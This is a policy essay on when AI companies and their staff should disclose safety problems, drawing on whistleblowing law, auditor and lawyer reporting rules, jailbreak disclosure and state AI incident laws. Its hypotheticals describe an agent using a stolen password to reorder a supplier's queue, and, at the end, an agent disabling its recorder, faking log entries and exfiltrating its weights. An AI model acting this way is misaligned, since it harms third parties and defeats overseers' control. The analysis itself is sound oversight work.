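*Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) divides the field into two groups. "Extrema ratio" theories (Latin for last resort) treat whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of individual conscience. "Deontic" theories treat it as a duty, and as an ordinary way for an organisation to answer for its conduct and correct itself. Ceva and Bocchiola think we need both kinds of theory to assess whistleblowing properly.

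The book *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* argues that individual dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. Whistleblowing becomes a duty when it is part of how an organisation holds itself to account. In an AI company, this could mean that the head of safety's job description includes sending any flagged problem still open after 30 days to a named outside body. Sending it would then be a routine part of the job and require no special courage.

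*Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, which responds to related work by Ceva and Ferretti, argues that disclosure should stay a last resort. It adds that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to stop wrongdoing and therefore in their responsibility. The second point holds for AI companies, where a junior engineer and a board member can both know about a problem but only the board member can order a fix. However, this is a reason to give senior people the routine duty to disclose, rather than to have no such duty.

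A bigger difficulty is that the company would have to set up an outside route in advance. Once it is avoiding a decision about a problem, it is unlikely to create a way to take that problem outside.

### When the company itself discloses

Most of this debate concerns an employee who acts against an employer. Much of it changes when the company makes the disclosure.

A company disclosing its own safety problem owes itself no loyalty, and its board or authorised executives can waive its confidentiality. De George's second and third conditions were meant to give the company a fair chance to act, so they lose most of their purpose here. The company still needs time to check the facts, but it can't reasonably use its committees' unfinished work as a reason not to warn the people it has endangered. Personal sacrifice is also a weaker argument against a duty to disclose, because the company created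 the danger and usually loses money and reputation, while an engineer who did not create it may lose a career.

However, the developer can't waive other people's confidentiality. The log of what an agent did may contain customers' documents, employees' personal details, or a security flaw in another company's software. Publishing the log might expose the company that the agent attacked. The developer may need to ask for consent, remove some details, or tell only the people who can act.

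The company also has a duty to warn those it endangers. American product liability law has a useful model for this. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose summaries of the law many courts consult, set out when a seller should warn people about a danger after a sale. The seller should do so when a reasonable seller would, which depends on four things:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
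- It can identify the people to warn, and can assume they don't know about the risk.
- It can reach them, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The rule does not require exhausting internal procedures first. It concerns people harmed by products, and it is uncertain how far courts would apply it to an AI model, or to an outsider like Hugging Face that a developer's agents attack. But the moral reasoning applies easily to these cases. If a developer knows that its agent has another company's passwords, it doesn't need to understand why the agent took them before warning that company.

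The case for telling the general public is weaker, because most people can do nothing to protect themselves and some may misuse the details. So a company can have a duty to warn an affected business immediately but good reason to delay a public report.

### Should going outside be a last resort?

The best argument for trying internal routes first is that a worried employee may be wrong. If the employee is worried that a recorder was off, a colleague might know that a second one kept running and could clear the matter up in five minutes, while an outsider might need weeks to find that out. A mistaken report inside the company takes a few days of work, but a mistaken public warning can interrupt customers' services and make people less likely to believe the next warning.

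If researchers expect colleagues to take every worry to the press, they may stop writing their worries down, and then nobody has a good record when a serious problem appears. External disclosure can also lower public confidence in a company that is handling its problems well.

But the internal process takes time, and the model may keep running in the meantime. An internal report also alerts anyone who would rather suppress it. They could delete logs, restrict the reporter's access or agree on a story before an outsider asks for the evidence. The danger may also grow, since an agent that ten people use in a lab might have a million users two months later.

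According to EBSCO, a publisher of research databases, experts generally favour using internal channels first, except when the danger is immediate. This is sensible, but "immediate" can mislead people about risks that are small each week and add up. An employee can wait a long time because no single week looks like an emergency.

### What waiting costs

Suppose the engineer's agent has a 2% chance of causing serious harm each week until someone fixes it. The chance of getting through one week safely is 98%. For two weeks it is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, and for *n* weeks it is 0.98ⁿ. Waiting two weeks therefore carries about a 4% risk of serious harm, and waiting ten weeks carries about an 18% risk.

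The risk is lower if the company might fix the problem in the meantime. The table shows the total chance of harm if the company has a fixed chance of solving the problem at the end of each week.

| Time spent waiting | No internal fix | 5% chance of a fix each week | 20% chance of a fix each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| 4 weeks | 7.8% | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| 10 weeks | 18.3% | 14.8% | 8.4% |

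A good internal process more than halves the ten-week risk, but a slow one barely changes it. If the weekly risk grows, waiting is more dangerous than the table shows. For example, if the risk is 2% in the first week, 4% in the second and 8% in the third, the total risk over the three weeks is about 13%.

The engineer may also be wrong about the danger. Suppose there is an even chance that it is real, and the 2% applies only if it is. Serious harm would cost $100 million, a false public alarm would cost $10 million, and a public disclosure would end a real danger at once. The engineer can go public today or wait one more week and then decide. Waiting is worth it only if

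*f* × (1 − *r*) × *C* > *r* × *p* × *H*

where *f* is the chance that the company's investigation settles the question this week, *r* is the chance that the danger is real, *C* is the cost of a false alarm, *p* is the weekly chance of harm if the danger is real, and *H* is the cost of that harm. The left side is the expected saving from catching a false alarm before it gets out. The right side is the expected harm from one more week.

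With these numbers, a week's delay costs 0.5 × 0.02 × $100 million, or $1 million. It saves *f* × $5 million, where *f* is the chance that the investigation settles the question that week. The two are equal when *f* is 20%.

Suppose the safety team spends the first two weeks trying to reproduce the behaviour, with a 40% chance each week of getting an answer. Each week of waiting saves an expected $2 million and costs $1 million, so the engineer should wait. Then the tests end without a clear result, the report goes into another team's queue, and the weekly chance of an answer falls to 5%. Another week of waiting now saves an expected $250,000 and still costs $1 million. Waiting is no longer worthwhile from the start of the third week, because nobody is making progress any more.

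The answer depends heavily on how confident the engineer is that the danger is real. At 80% confidence, waiting would be justified only if the investigation had at least an 80% chance of settling the matter that week. At 20% confidence, a 5% chance would be enough.

The right choice depends even more on who receives the report. If the engineer could report confidentially to a regulator, a false alarm might cost $1 million instead of $10 million. Each week of waiting could then save at most $500,000 but would cost $1 million, so the engineer should report at once, even if the internal investigation is going well. That investigation can continue in parallel.

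The company may reach a different answer from the same facts because a false alarm mostly hurts the company, while the serious harm mostly hurts other people. If it counts only the tenth of the harm that it would bear, a week's delay seems to cost $100,000, and it will keep waiting as long as the investigation has more than a 2% chance of an answer. Managers acting rationally in the company's interests can therefore wait much too long.

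Nobody can measure the 2% precisely, and a real disclosure might work slowly or not at all, which makes waiting look better. If disclosure had an even chance of ending the danger, the expected harm from a week's delay would be about half as large. The calculation is more useful for finding out what people disagree about. Two colleagues who argue over whether to "give it more time" may be disagreeing about how likely the investigation is to finish.

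### Tiered tests in UK and EU law

British law sets a stricter test for protection as the audience gets wider. The *Employment Rights Act 1996*, as amended by the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, protects workers who reveal certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including danger to someone's health or safety. To be protected when telling the employer, a worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show such wrongdoing or danger and that the disclosure is in the public interest.

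The worker can also go to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator the government has listed for the subject. The worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body's remit and that the information is substantially true, but they don't have to tell the employer first.

For other recipients, including journalists, section 43G adds several requirements. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not act for personal gain. The disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. One of the following must also hold:

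- The worker reasonably believes the employer will punish them for reporting to the employer or a prescribed person.
- There is no prescribed person for the matter, and the worker reasonably believes that the employer would conceal or destroy evidence.
- The worker has already reported substantially the same information to the employer or a prescribed person.

This condition makes outside disclosure a last resort, with exceptions for retaliation and forewarning. To judge whether the disclosure was reasonable, a tribunal considers who received it, how serious the failure is, whether it is continuing, and what the employer did about any earlier report. It also considers whether the disclosure breaks a duty of confidentiality that the employer owes to someone else. Under a separate section, a worker who discloses an "exceptionally serious" failure doesn't need to have reported it internally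 or to fear retaliation.

The 1998 text also required workers to act in good faith. Parliament removed that requirement in 2013, though a tribunal can still reduce compensation for bad faith. The change was sensible because an engineer who resents the company may still be right about the agent.

British law covers a private warning to an independent evaluator, or to a company that the agent attacked, under the same section as an interview with a newspaper. The worker can argue that the choice of recipient made the disclosure reasonable, but can't be sure that a tribunal will agree.

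The EU's whistleblower directive lets people report breaches of Union law directly to an authority, but under Article 15, someone who goes public is protected only in certain cases. In the standard case, the person has already reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and has seen no appropriate action in time. The authority has up to three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

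There are two exceptions. A person can go public straight away if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage. They can also do so if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or be unlikely to succeed, for example because someone might destroy evidence or the authority might be colluding with the wrongdoer.

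If the risk of serious harm is 2% a week, it adds up to about 23% over three months of waiting for an authority. The engineer's legal right to go public sooner would depend on whether a court regarded a small but continuing risk as an "imminent or manifest danger", which the directive doesn't settle. Its definitions also seem to leave out a private warning to an affected company, since that is neither a report to an authority nor a release to the public.

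Both laws protect individuals, so neither covers when a company should disclose a problem. A company can warn the people at risk long before any of its employees could safely go to the press.

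## How do other professions decide when to go outside?

Auditors, lawyers and computer security researchers often find problems that the organisation responsible would rather keep quiet, and their professions have rules for what to do if it takes no action. An American auditor must make sure that a regulator hears about certain problems within days. A lawyer can usually choose whether to disclose. A security researcher can publish after an agreed period. An AI company could draw on all of these rules in writing its own procedure.

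### Auditors have two deadlines of one business day

Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in December 1995. It applies when an accounting firm audits a company whose securities are registered with the SEC. According to the text in the U.S. Code, a problem reaches the SEC in five steps:

1. The auditor finds signs of an illegal act. It works out whether the act probably happened and how it would affect the company's accounts.
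2. Unless the act is clearly trivial, the auditor tells management as soon as practicable. It also makes sure that the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, knows about it.
3. The auditor reports directly to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, management and the board have not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure would probably lead the auditor to resign or to depart from its standard report.
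4. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. The auditor can resign instead of staying on, but it still has to send the report.

If the auditor reports to the board on a Monday, the SEC should know by Wednesday. The company gets the first chance to report itself, but if it doesn't, the auditor can go to the SEC without anyone's permission. The auditor only needs to check whether a document has arrived, not judge whether the board is acting in good faith.

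But the short deadlines start only when the auditor reports to the board under step 3. Before then, the company's action only has to be "timely", and the auditor decides what that means.

The disclosure is limited. According to the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission “Rule 10A-1”*, the company's notice names the company and the auditor, gives the date of the auditor's report and summarises it. The SEC keeps the notice confidential, as it does its investigation files. Nobody can privately sue the auditor over the contents of its report, but the SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send a report.

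The SEC has received about five of these reports a year since the rule began. Roughly 8,230 operating companies filed annual reports with it in 2023, which works out to about one such report a year for every 1,600 companies. The reports are often serious. *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 29 by May 2003. The SEC had taken action against eight of the companies and was still investigating ten. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem after talking to the SEC.

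People disagree about why auditors make so few of these reports. The accountants' professional body told the GAO that companies usually deal with an illegal act once their auditor raises it. The SEC similarly says that the threat of a report gives auditors leverage over management. John Dingell, the congressman who had requested the review, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats.

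The number of reports can't show whether the rule works, because there would be very few reports if the threat of reporting always worked and also if auditors ignored the rule. Enforcement records offer a little evidence that at least some auditors stayed silent when they should have reported. By 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, and five of those auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years. Later enforcement may have been weaker. Francine (2012), a blogger who writes about auditing, asked the SEC for its actions against auditors who had failed to report between January 2007 and September 2011, a period that includes the financial crisis. The SEC replied that it had found none in its records.

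### Lawyers must report up but can usually choose whether to report out

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct, which each US jurisdiction can adopt or change. Under one of these, *Rule 1.13* (2023), a company lawyer's client is the company and not its executives. If the lawyer knows that someone in the company is breaking the law in a way that is likely to harm the company substantially, the lawyer must normally take the matter to someone more senior, and to the board if the circumstances warrant it.

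A company's lawyer can go outside only if the board insists on a clear violation of the law, or fails to address one in time, and the lawyer reasonably believes the violation is reasonably certain to cause the company substantial injury. Even then, the lawyer is allowed but not required to speak, and can reveal only what is necessary to prevent the injury. Some places are stricter. The D.C. Bar, for example, notes that D.C.'s version of the rule does not expand what a company's lawyer can disclose.

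Two features of this rule would cause trouble in an AI company. First, the rule requires injury to the company, so a model that endangers strangers is covered only if the company would suffer too, perhaps through lawsuits. A separate confidentiality rule also permits some disclosures. Second, the permission excludes lawyers whom the company has hired to investigate a possible violation or to defend the company, so a law firm hired to investigate a flagged problem can't use it.

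The SEC's Part 205 rules cover lawyers who represent registered companies before it. Under the SEC (2012) text, a lawyer who has credible evidence that a material violation is reasonably likely reports it to the company's chief legal officer, even without knowing that anyone has broken the law. The chief legal officer must look into it and then either explain why there is no violation or try to get the company to deal with it. If the lawyer doesn't receive an appropriate response within a reasonable time, the lawyer takes the report to the audit committee, other independent directors or the whole board. A lawyer who thinks it would be futile to tell the chief legal officer and the chief executive can go directly to the directors.

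The company can give an "appropriate response" without fixing anything. If its directors agree, it can ask another lawyer to review the evidence, and that lawyer need only advise that the company has a "colorable defense", meaning one that is at least arguable. An AI company with a similar rule could answer almost any report by finding an expert who thinks the danger is debatable. But Part 205 also usefully requires a lawyer who finds the response inadequate to explain why to the executives and directors who received the report, so they can't later claim that everyone was satisfied.

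The lawyer may then give the SEC confidential information without the company's consent, to the extent necessary for one of three purposes:

- To prevent a violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors.
- To prevent perjury or a fraud on the SEC.
- To repair such an injury if the company used the lawyer's services in causing it.

This permission doesn't extend to journalists or to the people harmed.

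A company can also set up a special committee of independent directors to receive lawyers' reports. If the company materially fails to carry out the committee's recommendations, the committee can vote to tell the SEC. This is close to what an AI company needs when its internal oversight stalls, because part of the company is authorized in advance to report the rest. However, the SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025) estimates that 346 of about 11,484 companies and funds (3%) have such a committee or will set one up, and says that information reaches the SEC this way only in "rare cases".

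Enforcement has been weaker than it was for auditors. In March 2022, SEC Commissioner Allison Herren Lee said that the SEC had "never brought a single case" for a violation of the duty to report up, according to the law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2022). A lawyer who ignored the duty between 2003 and 2022 therefore had little reason to fear the SEC. Lawyers may still obey the rule, but this is hard to check because most of their reports would stay inside the company and nobody counts them.

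Most private AI companies fall outside Section 10A and Part 205 because they have not registered securities. The bigger obstacle to copying these rules is that they all depend on someone breaking the law. An agent that switches off its own recorder may be dangerous even if no one has done anything illegal.

### Security researchers publish when time runs out

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit. The person who finds one often has no contract with the vendor, the company that makes the software. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and keeps quiet for a limited time, known as an embargo, while the vendor prepares a fix. The finder can then publish without having to prove that the vendor broke the law or acted in bad faith.

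According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), embargoes under the older norms usually lasted a few months, during which the finder could still privately warn others affected by the flaw. A coordinator can help if the finder and the vendor don't trust each other, or if many vendors share the flaw. The best known is CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute that has taken reports since 1988. It arranges fixes among the affected vendors and publishes advisories once the vendors have deployed the fixes.

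How much the finder reveals depends on the timing. During the embargo, the vendor needs the full technical details, but the finder tells the public nothing. After the fix, publishing the flaw lets other people check the repair and learn from it. If the vendor has done nothing, publishing warns users but also helps attackers, and the deadline works largely because the vendor fears this.

Vendors and researchers arrived at this system after a long struggle, and it is now the accepted standard in computer security. Under it, no single vendor can suppress a finding forever. This experience is a good argument for the system, but it doesn't measure how much sooner vendors fix flaws when they have a deadline. The system also depends on goodwill, which can fail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and they attribute the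 publication to vendors making legal threats or breaking promises. They also say that more and more vendors pay for reports only if the finder signs a non-disclosure agreement, which can turn a temporary embargo into permanent silence.

### Applying the security rules to AI

The 2026 debate over AI flaws is mostly about jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that people who find a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of harmful request, often have no safe way to report it. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability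 programmes, if they have such programmes.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, and both authors have an interest in the matter, since Gleave runs a nonprofit that tests models for developers. Still, a company that sends only an automated reply to such an email has no working procedure for handling it.

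Fear of lawsuits may be part of the reason, since a written record that a company knew about a danger could help someone prove negligence. Section 10A protects auditors from a similar risk, but not the company that receives the report.

Anthropic has shown that a more open arrangement is possible. After the US government reportedly suspended access to the company's Fable 5 model over its cyber capabilities, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of the model. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other developers whose models have the same flaw. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports made through the channel, which excludes weapons.

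Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to accept reports all year round, publish its criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want agreements to let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would grade each report, notify all the affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, and publish figures on how long fixes take. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and can't make a developer respond.

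### Where the software comparison fails

Some model flaws have no patch. A programmer can often fix faulty code by changing a few lines, but a model's behaviour comes from its training, and more training may suppress a behaviour in one setting and leave it in another. Google says it doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both may be right about different flaws. If a flaw has no fix, publishing the attack method after 90 days could give attackers a tool that works for years. It would be better to disclose the flaw's existence, its severity and any way to limit the damage at the deadline, but keep the attack method private.

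The same jailbreak may also work on models from several developers. If the finder publishes once one developer has blocked it, but the others have never heard of it, the others' users are in more danger than before. It is unclear whether the agreements for paid programmes allow the finder to warn the other developers. CERT/CC already handles software flaws that affect many vendors, so this problem is easier to solve than a flaw with no patch, provided developers let finders share what they know.

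The comparison fails most seriously for models that a company uses only internally. An outsider can buy a program or open a chatbot account and look for flaws, but nobody outside can test an agent that runs only on the developer's own computers. That leaves no independent finder who is free to publish when the embargo ends. Auditing is a better comparison here, because an auditor works inside the company but has an outside duty that the company can't waive. Embedded evaluators have similar access but not the same duty. Transluce, for example, agreed with OpenAI not to publish results about internal models.

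### An agent on a supplier's system

Suppose an AI developer uses an agent internally to buy parts for its data centres. The agent has permission to check orders on a supplier's customer website and email the supplier's staff. On Thursday 25 February, a shipment is running late. The agent finds a supplier employee's password in an old email thread, uses it to enter the supplier's scheduling system, and moves the developer's order ahead of two other customers' orders.

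The safety team finds this in the agent's log on Monday 1 March and files a report. The chief operating officer, the head of purchasing and a company lawyer meet to discuss it. The head of purchasing doesn't want to upset the supplier during contract talks. Before the company admits anything, the lawyer wants to know whether the agent would do it again. They agree to "come back to it next month". Nobody has rejected the report, but the password still works and two other customers may be waiting for parts because of what the agent did.

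Now suppose the developer's board adopted an escalation policy six months earlier. The policy sets a short deadline for warning the supplier, because the supplier can change the password and restore the order queue, and a longer one for deciding what to do with the agent.

The policy also names an independent evaluator, which has agreed to receive unresolved reports in confidence. When anyone files a serious report, the company's software automatically sends the evaluator a receipt with a case number, the time, the severity and the name of any outside organisation affected. The receipt contains no logs or technical details.

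| Deadline | Who is responsible | What they must do | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | Safety engineer on duty | Cut the agent off from outside systems and preserve its logs | The head of safety does it that evening |
| Wednesday 3 March | Head of security | Warn the supplier | The evaluator tells the supplier on Thursday to contact the developer urgently |
| Monday 8 March | Chief operating officer | Decide in writing to fix the problem or accept the risk, with reasons and a completion date | The decision passes to the board's safety committee |
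| Monday 15 March | Chair of the safety committee | Make the decision instead | The company must notify the evaluator |
| Tuesday 16 March | Company secretary | Send the evaluator a notice, with a copy to the head of safety | The head of safety takes over |
| Wednesday 17 March | Head of safety | Send the evaluator the original report if no copy of the notice has arrived | The evaluator demands the file, using its receipt |
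| Wednesday 31 March | Evaluator | Give its findings to a regulator named in the policy if the company still has not decided | The company must publish that the deadline passed |

The head of security warns the supplier on Wednesday 3 March, and the supplier changes the password that afternoon. On 8 March the chief operating officer writes that the company will revisit the matter after the contract talks. That message doesn't count as a decision because it doesn't fix the problem or accept the risk, and it has no completion date. The safety committee can't find a time to meet by 15 March. No notice goes out on the 16th, so the head of safety sends the report on the 17th.

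The last few steps copy Section 10A almost exactly. The company has one business day to report itself, and if it doesn't, someone else has one more day to do so. The demand for written reasons resembles Part 205, and the fixed deadline that runs from the filing of the report comes from computer security. Section 10A's short deadlines start only after the auditor has decided that management failed to act. In the supplier case, the deadlines start earlier, so nobody has to accuse an executive for the process to move forward.

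The chair of the safety committee can extend the 15 March deadline once, by five business days, if the agent is still cut off and the supplier has received its warning. The chair must give a reason, and the evaluator receives a copy of it. Laws that require an earlier report override the timetable, as does immediate danger.

### Why the company has to commit in advance

On 8 March the chief operating officer has good reasons to avoid a disclosure. The contract talks are going well and the incident is embarrassing. Six months earlier the board had neither reason, so it could agree to a rule that its executives would not accept during a dispute.

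The policy also makes disclosure the default when people do nothing. The company discloses unless someone signs a written decision not to. Without the policy, someone has to approve a disclosure, so an executive can stop one by not replying to an email.

For this to work, the board must waive the company's own confidentiality in advance for reports under the policy, and authorise the head of safety to send them on the company's behalf. Sending them is then part of the head of safety's job and breaks no confidentiality agreement with the company. The evaluator's contract must allow it to warn the supplier and go to the regulator. The company can't waive the supplier's confidentiality, so it may also need a term in its supplier contracts that lets it share limited details with the evaluator.

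Because the board could later repeal the policy, the policy should say that any repeal takes effect only after 90 days, that the evaluator learns of it immediately, and that reports already open stay under the old rules. A determined company could still violate these terms. The auditor's duty comes from a statute, with fines for auditors who ignore it and protection from lawsuits for those who comply. No voluntary policy can provide all of that. For example, the developer can promise not to sue the evaluator, but it can't stop the supplier from suing the developer.

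### Objections

Executives could get around the deadline. They might persuade the safety team to classify the incident as a software bug, so that it is never reported as serious. They might also close the case on the last permitted day with a sentence about accepting the risk, or close it and open a new one to gain another two weeks. Some of these tricks are easy to block. Any employee should be able to file a report, a reopened case should keep its original date, and the evaluator should see every change to a case's severity rating. The evaluator could also read a random sample of closed cases each quarter.

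A thinly reasoned decision is harder to deal with, but Part 205 suggests a partial solution. If the head of safety thinks the company's answer is inadequate, the policy could require them to send a written dissent to the safety committee and the evaluator. The company would keep its right to decide, but the outside evaluator would learn that the company's own expert disagreed.

Staff might stop filing reports, perhaps on a lawyer's advice, because the record could go outside the company in two and a half weeks. None of this helps if they do, which is probably the best objection to the timetable. An auditor is less open to this pressure because it belongs to a separate firm and has its own legal duty to look for illegal acts. The developer could get some of the same protection by letting the evaluator search agents' logs without waiting for a report, but that would be expensive and require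 much wider access.

With a limit of 12 business days, the company will sometimes report things it doesn't yet understand, and others will object that the limit is too short for this reason. But the report goes first to an evaluator bound by confidentiality, so a false alarm takes only some staff time and may cause a little embarrassment. The company can state in the notice that it doesn't yet know why the agent used the password. It can also avoid the report by making a provisional decision, such as keeping the agent away from all outside systems until the team finishes its tests on 30 April. That counts as a decision because it controls the danger and has a date.

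Finally, an automatic step might overwhelm the evaluator with reports. Section 10A has produced only about five reports a year across thousands of companies, perhaps because organisations usually act before the deadline or because auditors rarely let the process get that far. The AI timetable would produce more, because it doesn't require an illegal act. The developer could start with the most serious category, such as an agent entering another organisation's system without permission, and add others once it knows how many reports the evaluator can handle.

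## What must AI companies report by law?

Any law that requires an earlier report overrides the timetable in the supplier example. The four that matter most for frontier developers are California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, which already apply, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect on 1 January 2027. All four require a company to report certain events to a public authority, even if its managers are still discussing them. However, many flagged problems fall outside all four laws.

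### Who has to report, and about what

The three state laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use essentially the same definitions. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

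Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident". All three laws define this as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
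- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

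Except for deception, every event on the list requires actual harm. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, none of the three states would clearly require a report.

The EU AI Act's safety requirements start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, for models deployed in the EU, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The European AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, can grant a waiver. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter specifies what to report and when. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance in another adequate way. The Code's list of serious incidents includes theft of weights, disruption to critical infrastructure and serious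 harm to fundamental rights, even if nobody dies and the damage is below $1 billion.

### The deadlines

| Law | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
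| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that one occurred | State emergency agency and attorney general |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovering the risk | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days | European AI Office |
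| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | European AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days | European AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | European AI Office |

SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", so a company could argue that it discovered an incident only when a committee agreed that one had occurred, even if its engineers had found the evidence three weeks earlier.

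Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described New York's 72-hour clock as starting when a company determines that an incident occurred, which would leave the same loophole. The final text, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), also starts the clock when the developer learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one occurred. A lawyer could still argue about the "or" between the two starting points. The Illinois General Assembly's text doesn't mention a determination, so it has the clearest rule for a company that hasn't decided whether an incident occurred.

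The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so it may not cover a case where an agent is about to cause a death but has not yet hurt or deceived anyone.

The EU also requires follow-up reports. While an incident remains unresolved, a signatory must send the AI Office one at least every four weeks, and then a final one within 60 days of resolving it. The American laws allow a developer to amend its first report but don't require it to, so a company making no progress on an incident could send each state one short notice and nothing more.

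### Penalties and secrecy

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation and a limit of $3 million for each later one. In all three states, the amount depends on how serious the violation is. Only large developers face these penalties, so a start-up with revenue of $400 million that trains a frontier model must report an incident, but these laws set no fine for failing to do so.

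The fines are small for large developers, since $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

State lawmakers had considered much higher penalties. An analysis for the California Legislature lists an amendment that cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

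The public doesn't see the incident reports. All three states exempt them from public-records requests, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules apply in Europe. Officials in each state must give lawmakers anonymised, combined information every year, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

Enforcement is hard to follow. New York and Illinois could not have penalized a missed report in 2026 because their reporting requirements had not taken effect. According to Kodama and Chen, the European Commission was due to start enforcing the European rules in August 2026. California's requirement has applied since January 2026, but outsiders cannot count the reports the state has received or check whether any arrived late.

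### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order meant to override state AI laws. It relies on lawsuits by the Justice Department and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. The order doesn't repeal any state law by itself; that would take a court ruling or an Act of Congress.

States kept legislating despite the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act a week later, and Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Capitol News Illinois reported Pritzker as saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to. A developer that ignores the state deadlines because of the order is counting on the outcome of a future court case.

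Under all three laws, state officials can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's own, and a developer can then follow the federal rule instead. New York would still require a copy of each incident report when the developer sends it to the federal authorities. Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits.

SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract might prevent the developer from reporting to California.

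### An agent that fakes its own log

Suppose that on the morning of Monday 1 March 2027, the safety team recovers the commands missing from the engineer's log. During an ordinary internal task, the agent switched off the recorder, filled the gap with invented entries, and copied its own weights to a rented server outside the company. As far as the team can tell, nobody has been harmed.

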